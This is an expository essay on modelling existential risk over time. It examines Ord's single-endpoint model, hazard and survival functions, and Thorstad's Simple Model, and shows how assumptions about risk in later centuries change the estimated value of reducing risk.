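# Modelling existential risk over time, and the limits of treating it as one present event with a single endpoint

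## The single-endpoint model and the terms needed to examine it

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is one kind. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period. The period matters because a 20 percent risk over the next hundred years is very different from a 20 percent risk over the next million years. Philosophers and economists who study the long-term future use estimates of this risk to judge how much effort to put into reducing it, which requires a model of how the future might go. The simplest, the single-endpoint model, puts all the danger at the present moment, so that humanity either ends now or lasts until one fixed date.

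The definition depends heavily on the word "potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares two well-known definitions. Nick Bostrom's, from 2013, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's, from 2020, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two as essentially equivalent, because extinction destroys potential and because Ord uses "humanity" broadly enough to include any worthy successors to our species. The word "premature" in Bostrom's definition excludes endings such as the heat death of the universe, which will eventually end humanity but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

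Several catastrophes on Greaves's list leave people alive. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with technological civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. In such cases extinction can come long after the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a regime that uses mass surveillance to rule out any rebellion, lasts for thousands of years and ends when a supervolcano starves everyone. They date the catastrophe to the takeover because most of the loss occurs then.

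They also raise a harder case, in which people living under the regime have a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but odd to insist that it is one if the people later escape, because the loss was then not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability). The definition used here still requires permanence, so under it, a regime that people eventually overthrow is a disaster of some other kind.

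### The future as an area under a curve

The clearest statement of the single-endpoint model is in Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (2025). Ord wanted a way to compare very different actions for the distant future, such as preventing a catastrophe, speeding up progress or improving the values that guide society.

The framework starts from a single curve. Let t be time in years, with the present at t = 0, and let v(t) be the value humanity realises per year at time t. The function v(t) is humanity's trajectory. It stops at an end date, τ, which is also the length of the future in years. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve:

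V = ∫ v(t) dt from 0 to τ = v̄τ

Here v̄ is the average value per year over the whole stretch. The second equality is just the definition of an average, but it is convenient, because it replaces a curve whose shape nobody knows with two numbers. (Nobody knows those either, though they often cancel, as will appear.)

Ord leaves open what the value consists of. For a classical utilitarian, v(t) would be all the happiness at time t minus all the suffering. Someone else could include knowledge, art or the environment, or subtract something for inequality. Ord asks only that value be at least roughly quantitative and separable across time, so that each period makes its own contribution and the contributions sum to the total. Separability excludes some theories, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. On that view, the contribution of one century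 depends on who lives in all the others, so value cannot be drawn as a curve over time.

Ord applies no pure time preference, meaning he does not count a benefit for less merely because it comes later. A good year 50,000 years from now counts as much as an equally good year today. Other things being equal, a future a thousand times as long is therefore a thousand times as valuable. Typical species last roughly a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion more. Ord compares the whole future with the current century using the product (v̄/v₀) × (τ/100), where v₀ is the value per year at present. A million-year future that stays only as good as the present is worth 10,000 centuries like this one.

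### How Ord adds existential risk

So far the curve describes one future that is certain to happen. To bring risk in, Ord supposes that there is some probability of an existential catastrophe in our own time and places all of it at t = 0. If the catastrophe happens, the future is worth approximately zero. If it does not, humanity gets the full V and continues to τ. An action that lowers the risk multiplies the probability of survival by a factor γp, slightly greater than 1, and its value is

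δV = (γp − 1) v̄τ

In Ord's example, the near-term risk is 20 percent, so the chance of survival is 80 percent. An action raises that chance by one percentage point, to 81 percent. Then γp = 81/80 = 1.0125, and by the formula the action's value is 1.25 percent of v̄τ.

In plain expected value, the action raises the worth of the future from 0.80 v̄τ to 0.81 v̄τ, a gain of 0.01 v̄τ. That is 1.25 percent of the future's expected value before the action, and 1 percent of its value if survival were certain. Ord's formula omits the factor of 0.80 because it is meant for comparing interventions, and the near-term risk reduces the value of all of them by the same proportion. A permanent improvement to society, for example, also comes to nothing if society ends first. Multiplying the formula's result by 0.80 gives the expected gain from a single action. For a million-year future at the present level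 of value, the gain of 0.01 v̄τ is equivalent to 10,000 years of the present world.

The model makes comparisons simple. One of the idealised changes in Ord's chapter is an "enhancement", which makes every moment of the future better by the same proportion. If it multiplies v(t) by γv, its value is (γv − 1) v̄τ, the same expression with a different factor in front. We don't need to know how long the future is or how good it will be to choose between an enhancement of 1 percent and the action in the example. Both values contain v̄τ, which cancels, and the action is better because 1.0125 is greater than 1.01.

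The model makes two independent simplifications. The first, about timing, is that all the risk occurs at the present moment, t = 0, and whoever survives it is safe until τ. The second, about outcomes, is that only one kind of catastrophe is possible, and it is final and has zero value. A modeller could drop only the timing assumption by letting the risk of extinction continue over the centuries. Another option is to keep the risk at t = 0 but allow other outcomes, such as a collapse from which civilisation recovers.

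Ord defends each of them briefly. On timing, Ord expects the approximation to be fairly accurate as long as "our time" is less than one percent of τ, which allows up to 10,000 years in a million-year future. Moving a catastrophe from the end of our time to its beginning changes only the value realised in between, which is a small fraction of the total. This is a good reason for treating the risk of the next century as if it all fell today, but it is not relevant to risk after our time, which the model sets to zero.

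Ord considers a catastrophe that leaves a tenth of the future's value intact, which is about the most that could remain for the event to count as existential. Preventing it saves nine tenths of V instead of all of it, so the action is worth 10 percent less than the formula implies. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about τ. The argument assumes that what remains is worth between zero and a tenth of V. If the catastrophe led to a future as bad as the good one would have been good, with a value of −V, preventing it would be worth twice what the formula implies.

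In the chapter, Ord calls this treatment of risk a "highly simplified account" and says that a full one, with existential risk unfolding over time, would have to include uncertainty over trajectories or over τ. The fully general way to do this is to compare probability distributions over whole trajectories, and the other way he names is to attach a hazard curve to each trajectory. In his 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, about whether faster progress might also hasten humanity's end, Ord again lists a model of existential risk with a time-varying hazard rate among the work that would help.

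### Hazard and survival

Hazard curves come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death or a failure. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, applied its tools to the human species. Let T be the unknown date of the catastrophe. The survival function is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

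The survival probability starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. When T is the date of an existential catastrophe, rather than of extinction specifically, "survival" means that humanity's potential is intact. In the story of the surveillance state, people go on living for thousands of years after T.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at t, given that none has happened yet. Over a short interval Δt, the chance is about h(t)Δt. In terms of the survival function,

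h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t)

The hazard rate, −S′(t)/S(t), is the speed at which the survival probability is falling, divided by S(t) so that it covers only the histories that have survived so far. Sandberg distinguishes it from the event density, −S′(t), which is the rate at which catastrophes occur among all the histories, counted from the start. The density must eventually fall because fewer histories remain for a catastrophe to end, but the hazard rate need not fall, so a civilisation that has lasted a thousand years may be in as much danger as it was on the first day.

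The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up from now to t, or the area under the hazard curve so far. The link to survival takes one step of calculus. The expression −S′(t)/S(t) is the derivative of −ln S(t), where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding it up from 0 to t, with S(0) = 1, yields H(t) = −ln S(t), and therefore

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build their economic model on the same relation and call the area under the entire hazard curve "cumulative risk". The name could mislead, because the quantity is not a probability and can exceed 1. A value of 1 leaves a 37 percent chance of survival, and a value of 3 leaves 5 percent.

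### From a risk per century to a rate per year

Published estimates of existential risk usually come as a probability over some period, while a model that runs through time needs a rate. If the hazard is constant over a period of n years and the probability of catastrophe in that period is p, then 1 − p = exp(−hn), and so

h = −ln(1 − p)/n

If the hazard is constant over the century, the 20 percent risk in Ord's example gives h = −ln(0.8)/100, or about 0.00223 a year. Dividing 20 percent by 100 gives 0.002, which is too low because a constant hazard of 0.002 a year produces a risk of only 18.1 percent over the century.

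The gap has the same origin as a more serious mistake, which is adding up the probabilities of successive periods. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent in every century for a civilisation that enters it intact. In the first century, 20 percent of the possible histories end. The second century can end only 20 percent of the remaining 80 percent, which is 16 percent, so the risk over both centuries is 36 percent rather than the 40 percent that addition would give. Survival probabilities multiply (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Cumulative hazards add, because cumulative hazard is the negative logarithm of the survival probability, and multiplying numbers adds their logarithms.

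| Centuries | Sum of the separate 20 percent risks | Actual probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.223 |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0.446 |
| 5 | 100% | 67.2% | 1.116 |
| 10 | 200% | 89.3% | 2.231 |

Adding up the risk from each century overstates the total risk. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the sum reaches 100 percent in the fifth century, although the chance of surviving all five is still about a third. After that, the sum exceeds 100 percent and can't be a probability. The error is small when the risk is very low. At 1 in 1,000 per century, the sum over ten centuries is 1 percent and the true figure is 0.996 percent.

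### The expected value of a future that may end at any time

With a survival function in hand, Ord's area under the curve becomes an expected value. Keep for now the assumption that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The value of the year around t then counts only if the catastrophe has not yet happened, and the probability of that is S(t). Weighting each moment accordingly,

Expected value = ∫ S(t)v(t) dt

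with the integral running from the present to whatever date would end the future anyway, or to infinity if there is none. The survival function enters exactly as a discount factor would. A constant hazard of 0.00223 a year has the same effect on the sum as discounting at 0.223 percent a year. The reason for it is different, however: later years count for less because humanity may not reach them, and not because anyone cares less about the people in them. Ord accepts that risk can justify something like discounting, but would avoid building in a hazard rate from outside, preferring a treatment in which the rate can vary and people's choices can change it.

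The single-endpoint model is a special case of this integral in which S(t) drops from 1 to 0.80 at t = 0 and stays there until τ. The expected value is then 0.80 v̄τ, as before. The hazard spikes at the present moment, adding 0.223 to the cumulative hazard, and is then zero until τ. Ord's action shrinks the spike by about 0.0124, to 0.211, which multiplies the expected value by exp(0.0124), the earlier factor of 1.0125.

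If the same 20 percent risk is spread over the first century as a constant hazard of 0.00223 a year, S(t) falls to 0.80 by year 100 instead of starting there. If the hazard then drops to zero, the two versions give the same S(t) for every later year. If the hazard continues at the same rate, S(t) falls to 0.64 by year 200 and 0.11 by year 1,000, and the expected time to catastrophe is about 450 years, even if the Earth would have stayed habitable for a billion.

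## When the shortcut is accurate and when it misleads

The running example of a 20 percent risk is enough to check the condition Ord sets for placing near-term risk at t = 0, which is that the risky period should last less than one percent of τ. Let v be constant, so that years of the present world can serve as the unit of value. With all the risk at t = 0, the future is worth 0.80τ. Now let the same risk arrive at a constant hazard over the first 100 years and then stop. The expected number of years within that century is

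(1 − 0.80)/h = 0.20/0.00223 ≈ 89.6

Humanity reaches each of the remaining τ − 100 years with probability 0.80, so the expected total is 0.80τ + 9.6 years. Spreading the risk over the century adds 9.6 years whatever the value of τ, because a catastrophe during the century happens after about 48 years on average, and 20 percent of 48 is 9.6.

| τ (years) | Future, all risk at t = 0 | Future, risk spread over 100 years | Difference | Gain from raising survival to 81 percent, all risk at t = 0 | Same gain, risk spread |
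|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 169.6 | 6% | 2 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 809.6 | 1.2% | 10 | 9.54 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,009.6 | 0.12% | 100 | 99.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,009.6 | 0.001% | 10,000 | 9,999.54 |

A century is one percent of 10,000 years, so the third row is at the limit of Ord's condition. There the shortcut undervalues the future by 0.12 percent and overvalues the action by about half a percent. It overvalues the action because preventing a catastrophe in year 60 saves only τ − 60 years, while the shortcut counts all τ. If all the risk fell at the end of the century, the gain would be 0.01(τ − 100), and the shortcut would be too high by about 1 percent. So if the risky period is shorter than one percent of τ, the error is at most about one percent, which is small compared with our uncertainty about τ.

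When v changes over time, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the share of the future's value that falls in the risky period, rather than the period's share of the years. If life gets much better later, the first century holds a smaller share of that value and the approximation improves.

### The same century with no safety after it

If the hazard of 0.00223 a year instead never stops, the expected duration of the future is 1/h, or about 448 years. An action that raises first-century survival from 80 to 81 percent, but leaves the hazard in later centuries unchanged, gains about half a year within the first century and 0.01 × 448 years after it, or about 5 years in total. The single-endpoint model with τ = 1,000,000 gives 10,000 years for the same action, which is about 2,000 times too high.

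Nearly all of the error comes from assuming that survivors are safe until τ, as changing one assumption at a time shows. If the first century's risk moves to t = 0 and the hazard resumes in year 100, the gain hardly changes, at 5.5 years instead of 5.0. If the risk stays spread over the century and the hazard then drops to zero, the gain is 9,999.5 years.

Ord's one percent condition rules out this case only if the modeller chooses τ carefully. A million years is how long humanity would last if nothing went wrong after year 100. With that as τ, a century is only 0.01 percent of τ, and the case wrongly passes. If the hazard continues, a humanity that survives the first century can expect to end about 548 years from now, and a century is 18 percent of that. With τ set to 548 years, the condition fails, as it should, and the shortcut's formula gives 5.5 years, which is a decent answer. This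 correction is simple, but it requires an estimate of the risk after the first century, which the shortcut was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How low the later risk has to be

A modeller can work out in advance how much safety the shortcut needs. Let x be the cumulative hazard from the end of the risky period to τ. If the later hazard is constant and the risky period is short, the survivors can expect to last for a fraction

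(1 − exp(−x))/x

of the time up to τ. For x = 0.02 the fraction is 99 percent, and for x = 1 it is 63 percent. The shortcut is therefore accurate to about one percent only if the total risk over the whole of the rest of the future is no more than about 2 percent. In a million-year future with roughly 10,000 centuries, that is a very demanding requirement.

| Risk per century after the first | x for τ = 1,000,000 | Expected share of the remaining time | Gain from raising first-century survival to 81 percent |
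|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 99% | 9,900 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 6,300 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% | 100 years |
| 20 in 100 | 2,231 | 0.04% | 5 years |

At 1 in 1,000 per century, which most people would call safe, the shortcut is already ten times too high.

If the modeller chose τ = 1,000,000 because typical species last that long, x should include only the later risks that other species did not face. The figure already reflects natural risk, so adding that risk to x would count it twice. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites Ord's estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A constant risk of that size gives an expected lifespan of about a million years, roughly equal to τ.

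The test also works on a case between the two extremes. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán considers a world with a 20 percent risk over the first century, 0.01 percent a year after that, and an end at 10,000 years. The future is worth about 5,117 years, and an action that halves the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years. The shortcut would value the same action at about 45 years, which is 57 percent too high. Here x is 0.0001 × 9,900, or 0.99, so the formula gives a fraction of 63 percent. Multiplying 45 by that fraction gives about 28, close to the actual 28.6. Muñoz Morán is more critical of simple heuristics for the value of reducing risk in general, concluding that they suit only a handful of restricted scenarios, usually ones in which value and risk are the same in every period.

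Published estimates have made this mistake. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion spent on biosecurity cut biological risk by 1 percent. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) recalculates the cost with a total risk of 20 percent in every century and spending that reduces risk only in the present one. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, again a factor of 2,000. With a continuing risk of 1 percent per century, it is $1,800 to $5,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so whether they or biosecurity are the better use of money depends on the assumption about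 later centuries.

None of this proves that later risk is high. A modeller who is unsure about it should average the action's value across the possible scenarios, not average the risk itself. If there is a 10 percent chance of complete safety after the first century and a 90 percent chance that risk continues at 20 percent per century, the action is worth 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 5, or about 1,000 years. The shortcut then overstates this value by a factor of ten instead of 2,000. Treating the average risk of 18 percent per century as constant would give about 5 or 6 years.

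William MacAskill, a philosopher who commented on Ord's chapter online, thinks most of the probability is plausibly split between a small τ, with extinction in the next thousand years, and a very large τ, with survival for billions of years. On this view, the shortcut needs only one extra factor, the probability that humanity becomes safe once it gets through the dangerous period.

### Comparisons that survive the error

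Ord built the model to compare kinds of action, and a 2,000-fold error may not matter for that purpose, because later risk, like near-term risk, can reduce the value of all the actions in the same proportion. In the million-year shortcut, an enhancement that makes every year 1 percent better has an expected value of 8,000 years, and raising survival from 80 to 81 percent is worth 10,000 years. If the hazard continues forever, the values are 4.5 and 5.0 years. Both have fallen by more than 99.9 percent, and raising survival is still worth more. The relative gap is smaller because the enhancement also improves the first century, which humanity survives at least partway through in most possible histories.

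The defence fails for actions whose value does not depend on how long the future is. One example is what Ord calls an advancement, which brings the whole trajectory forward so that humanity reaches every later level of value sooner. If the end date stays the same, a one-year advancement roughly exchanges one year at the present level for one year at the final level, however many years lie between. Ord calculates that in a million-year future, a one-year advancement is about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term, provided that the eventual gain in value per year is similar to v̄. If the hazard continues at 20 percent per century and humanity reaches its high plateau soon, the equivalent improvement is closer to one in 400.

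Under the shortcut, an action that improves the chance of survival by one part in 10,000 is a hundred times better than the one-year advancement. With continuing risk, the advancement is about 25 times better than that action. The comparison between biosecurity and global health fails for the same reason, because most of the benefit of saving a life from malaria arrives within decades.

### When a catastrophe can count as zero

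The shortcut also simplifies by setting the value of everything after a catastrophe to zero. If a fraction q of V remains, the true value of preventing the catastrophe is (1 − q) times what the shortcut gives. If q is at most a tenth, which is Ord's upper limit, the error is at most about 10 percent.

The shortcut is accurate if the future after survival is clearly good and the future after catastrophe is worth little or nothing. It is less reliable when the surviving future could be bad. MacAskill points out that v̄ could be anywhere between the best possible value and its negative, and that if the future is worth zero or less, making it longer does no good. The shortcut can mislead even when the expected value is positive. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 60 percent chance of a future worth +100 and a 40 percent chance of one worth −100. The average is +20. A catastrophe that leaves behind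 a world worth +10, a tenth of the good future, destroys only half of the expected value, so the shortcut overstates the loss by a factor of two.

MacAskill also objects that the shortcut leaves out the value other civilisations might create. If humanity died out, another species on Earth might eventually develop technology, or an alien civilisation might settle the same stars. MacAskill thinks one could reasonably give each of these a 90 percent chance and expect such civilisations to be about as good as ours. Either assumption alone would put q at around 0.9 for someone who cares about value wherever it occurs, and the shortcut would then overstate the value of preventing extinction about tenfold. Ord can answer that the curve was never meant to include other civilisations, but someone deciding what to do may still want to count them. The 90 percent figures are only illustrations, and nobody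 has good evidence for them.

The size of q also matters when choosing between projects that prevent different catastrophes. Suppose one project lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, and another lowers the chance of a permanent tyranny by 0.6 percentage points. The shortcut favours the first because it assigns both catastrophes a value of zero. But if the good future is worth V and the tyranny −V, preventing the tyranny gains 2V. The second project is then better, with an expected gain of 0.012V compared with 0.010V for the first. A collapse from which civilisation may recover fits neither endpoint, because its value depends on whether and when civilisation recovers.

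### Questions that need a risky period

Even where the shortcut gives the right total, it cannot be used to answer some questions, such as when to act, because its risky period has no length. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) weighs the reasons for working early against those for waiting. Research on a specific danger is often better done late, when people can see what the danger looks like, and Ord thought it quite plausible that doing it too soon could reduce its value by more than nine tenths. Work that corrects the direction of the whole effort, trains people or brings more of them in is better done early because its benefits accumulate. How to divide effort between the two depends on when the danger will come. Ord was thinking mainly of decades, and considered it quite plausible that the 22nd century holds more existential risk than the 21st.

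Owen Cotton-Barratt leaned the other way in a technical report. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, summarised the report as favouring earlier work and work on risks that might come early, other things being equal. The reasons are that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work on any one risk brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably be working on the later ones. The two positions are compatible, since Ord's case for waiting applies to detailed research on a distant threat and Cotton-Barratt's finding applies to effort in general. Both arguments need a spread of possible dates, because if all the danger is at t = 0, there is no later date to save effort for.

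The shortcut also cannot distinguish between preventing a danger and postponing it. Suppose an action raises survival at year 100 from 80 to 81 percent, but the avoided risk returns during the next century, leaving survival at year 200 unchanged. If humanity is safe after that, the action gains about one year, but entering the one-point improvement into the single-endpoint model gives a gain of 10,000 years.

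In the shortcut, people who live during the risky period either die at once or face no danger. If the risk is instead spread over the century, raising survival to 81 percent gains them about 0.54 expected years between now and year 100, while the shortcut gives 1.0. The difference is trivial in the million-year total, but the shortcut's estimate is too high by almost a factor of two for someone who cares mainly about the present century.

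A decision can also depend mainly on how long people spend in danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines programmes that speed up science, which bring benefits sooner but can add a year to the time people spend in a perilous period. Under forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, a programme that accelerates science by a year must also cut the annual risk by about 2 percent of its level to lower the overall risk of extinction. To produce such a figure, a model must include both the length of the perilous period and the risk in each of its years.

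*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to transformative AI, which would make people richer while exposing them to a risk of extinction. In one version of the model, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption adds a steady amount to the hazard each year. Whether the risk is worth considering depends largely on how fast extra consumption loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value quickly, they gain little from further growth and should accept very little risk for it. The choice is close only if the value declines slowly. People receive these gains year by year while they face the hazard, so a model that puts the catastrophe at t = 0 cannot count them.

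## Choosing how the hazard changes over time

The hazard after the first century can change an action's value by a factor of 2,000, so a modeller has to choose the shape of the hazard curve as carefully as its starting level. The table lists five basic shapes. Hazards from separate dangers add, so a modeller can sum these shapes to produce more complicated curves.

| Shape | Hazard h(t) | Survival S(t) | Example | S at year 1,000 |
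|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | h | exp(−ht) | 20 percent per century | 11% |
| Steadily falling | h₀ exp(−dt) | exp(−(h₀/d)(1 − exp(−dt))) | Starts at 0.00223 a year and halves every century | 72% |
| High, then low | h₁ until year c, then h₂ | exp(−h₁t) until year c, then exp(−h₁c − h₂(t − c)) | 0.00223 a year for 200 years, then 0.00001 | 63% |
| Rising | h₀ exp(bt) | exp(−(h₀/b)(exp(bt) − 1)) | Starts at 0.00223 a year and doubles every century | practically 0 |
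| Single spike | Zero except at one date | 1 before the date, w after it | w = 0.8 | 80% |

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg derives the constant hazard from disasters that arrive at a rate λ, each with a probability p of killing everyone. If the survivors always rebuild the population before the next disaster, the hazard is h = pλ, the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−pλt), and the sizes of the disasters matter only through p. However long a civilisation has lasted, its expected remaining time is 1/h. Sandberg uses the constant hazard to model state risk, which builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit. A constant hazard also roughly fits other species. Among foraminifera, a group of marine microorganisms, the extinction rate rises with a species' age, but only from 0.08 per million years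 at age one million to 0.17 at age 40 million.

Economists use a constant hazard when they discount future benefits for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy them. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year. Matthew Rendall's forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) applies that rate to longer periods. At that rate, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible and the other two much too low, so a rate that suits climate policy over one century need not hold over thousands of years.

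The hazard can fall steadily because humanity grows. If the population grows exponentially, it takes an ever larger disaster to kill everyone, and in Sandberg's model the hazard then falls exponentially too. Humanity may still die out early, but if it survives the early period, it can last more or less forever. A growing number of separate settlements has the same effect, unless disasters strike many of them at once.

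The high-then-low shape represents the time of perils, the hypothesis that the hazard is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. A rising hazard resembles human mortality, in which the risk of death grows roughly exponentially with age. In the table's example, the probability of survival falls to 72 percent after one century, 38 percent after two and about 10 percent after three. Sandberg thinks dangerous new technologies could make the hazard rise by adding one state risk after another, though population growth offset these added risks until recently.

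A spike represents transition risk, the risk that comes with a step into a new condition, however long the step takes. It multiplies the survival probability by w and adds −ln w to the cumulative hazard. If nobody knows the date, the survival curve falls gradually instead of all at once, but by the same total amount. The date affects survival in the distant future only if it changes w or the hazard that follows. Sandberg concludes that people may want to postpone a risky step indefinitely if it leaves the state risk unchanged, but should take it early if it would lower the state risk and haste wouldn't make the step more dangerous. With a state risk of 20 percent per century, waiting a century reduces the chance of survival by a fifth.

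These shapes are easiest to compare when S(t) is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because ln S(t) = −H(t). A constant hazard then appears as a straight line sloping down, a change in the hazard as a bend, and a spike as a vertical drop.

### Disasters that come in clusters

Sandberg's first derivation assumes that humanity recovers fully between disasters. If recovery is slow, a smaller disaster can wipe out a population still weak from the last one. Over periods much longer than the recovery time, the survival curve is still roughly exponential, with a somewhat higher hazard. The increase can be large when one disaster makes another more likely.

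Suppose that disasters happen once every 1,000 years on average, recovery takes 100 years, and a second disaster during recovery kills everyone. If the disasters are independent, the chance of a second one during recovery is 9.5 percent, and the long-run hazard of extinction is about 1 in 11,500 a year. Now suppose the first disaster makes others five times as frequent until recovery is complete, perhaps because it starts wars. The chance of a second disaster during recovery rises to 39 percent, and the hazard of extinction rises to about 1 in 2,700 a year.

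Sandberg warns that when the correlation is strong, the survival curve can be misleading even if it is correct. The curve averages over many histories, some with a run of disasters and others with almost none. Human societies also have long memories, so their response to one disaster can raise or lower the risk of the next for a long time.

### When humanity has a chance of lasting for ever

A falling hazard does not guarantee any chance of permanent survival. Humanity has a positive probability of lasting for ever if and only if the cumulative hazard, H(t), approaches a finite limit as t increases. The probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), and its limit, S(∞), is the probability that the catastrophe never happens. Because H(t) never falls, it either approaches a finite limit, H(∞), or grows without bound. If it approaches a limit, S(∞) = exp(−H(∞)), which is greater than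 zero. If it grows without bound, S(∞) is zero.

A constant hazard fails the test however small it is, because it adds up to infinity if it continues for ever. The high-then-low example fails for the same reason, since its hazard stays at 0.00001 a year after the initial high period. The hazard that starts at 0.00223 a year and halves every century passes because the cumulative hazard approaches 0.322, which leaves a 72 percent chance of never having a catastrophe.

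A hazard can also fall towards zero and still make eventual catastrophe certain. Take h(t) = 0.00223/(1 + t/100), which falls to half its starting level after 100 years and a third after 200. The cumulative hazard, H(t) = 0.223 ln(1 + t/100), grows without bound, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But H(t) grows so slowly that humanity has a 13 percent chance of lasting a million years, and the expected duration is infinite. Something will presumably end the future at some date τ anyway, so what matters in practice is how large H(t) becomes before then, and a modeller shouldn't reject a hazard curve merely because it makes eventual catastrophe certain.

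### Thorstad's Simple Model

The constant hazard is the basis of Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk may be worth much less than its advocates think. Thorstad presented it in a 2022 working paper and revised it as *High risk, low reward* (2023). The Simple Model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, counts time in centuries. Each century that humanity completes is worth v, each carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is

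V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. People who survive have completed one century, worth v, and face the same future as before, worth V. Together these are worth

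v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The value of the action is the extra chance of survival times what survival is worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The value of the action doesn't depend on r, because a higher r gives the action more risk to remove but shortens the future that it saves, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20 percent or at 2 percent, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. In the earlier example, raising survival from 80 to 81 percent cuts the risk by a twentieth, so it is worth a twentieth of a century, the same 5 years as before.

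Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In the Simple Model, the first belief doesn't support the second, though they tend to assume it does. Thorstad then tries to restore the astronomical value by changing the model's assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Value of cutting risk by a fraction f | f = 10%, r = 20% | f = 10%, r = 0.2% |
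|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Model | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value per century grows linearly | fv/r | 0.5v | 50v |
| Value grows with the square of time | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Value grows with the cube of time | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | 75 million v |
| The action cuts risk in every century | fv/((1 − f)r) | 0.56v | 56v |

Growth in value matters most when risk is low, because when risk is high humanity is unlikely to survive to the more valuable later centuries. Value would grow cubically if humanity settled space in all directions at a constant speed, but even then, at 20 percent risk, a 10 percent cut is worth only about 60 centuries like ours. If value instead grows exponentially by at least 25 percent per century, which is only about 0.22 percent a year, the growth offsets a 20 percent risk and the total expected value is infinite. Thorstad finds indefinite exponential growth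 implausible. At 2.1 percent a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and being a million times richer doesn't make someone's life a million times better.

Making the action last longer gains surprisingly little. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth exactly N centuries. Cutting risk by 90 percent in every century, from 20 percent to 2 percent, is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad also considers measuring the cut in percentage points instead of as a fraction. Removing one point of risk is worth 0.05v when the total is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent, so this measure further weakens the case for anyone who thinks the risk is high.

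### Why the time of perils has to be short and its end very safe

The remaining option is to let the risk fall. Suppose it stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to s for ever. The safe future is worth V_safe = v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it. An action that cuts this century's risk by f is then worth

fv(1 − (1 − r)ᴺ) + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V_safe

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. In the second, fr is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of then surviving the other dangerous ones. Any astronomical value has to come from this second term. With r = 20 percent and f = 10 percent, Thorstad gets these values:

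| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

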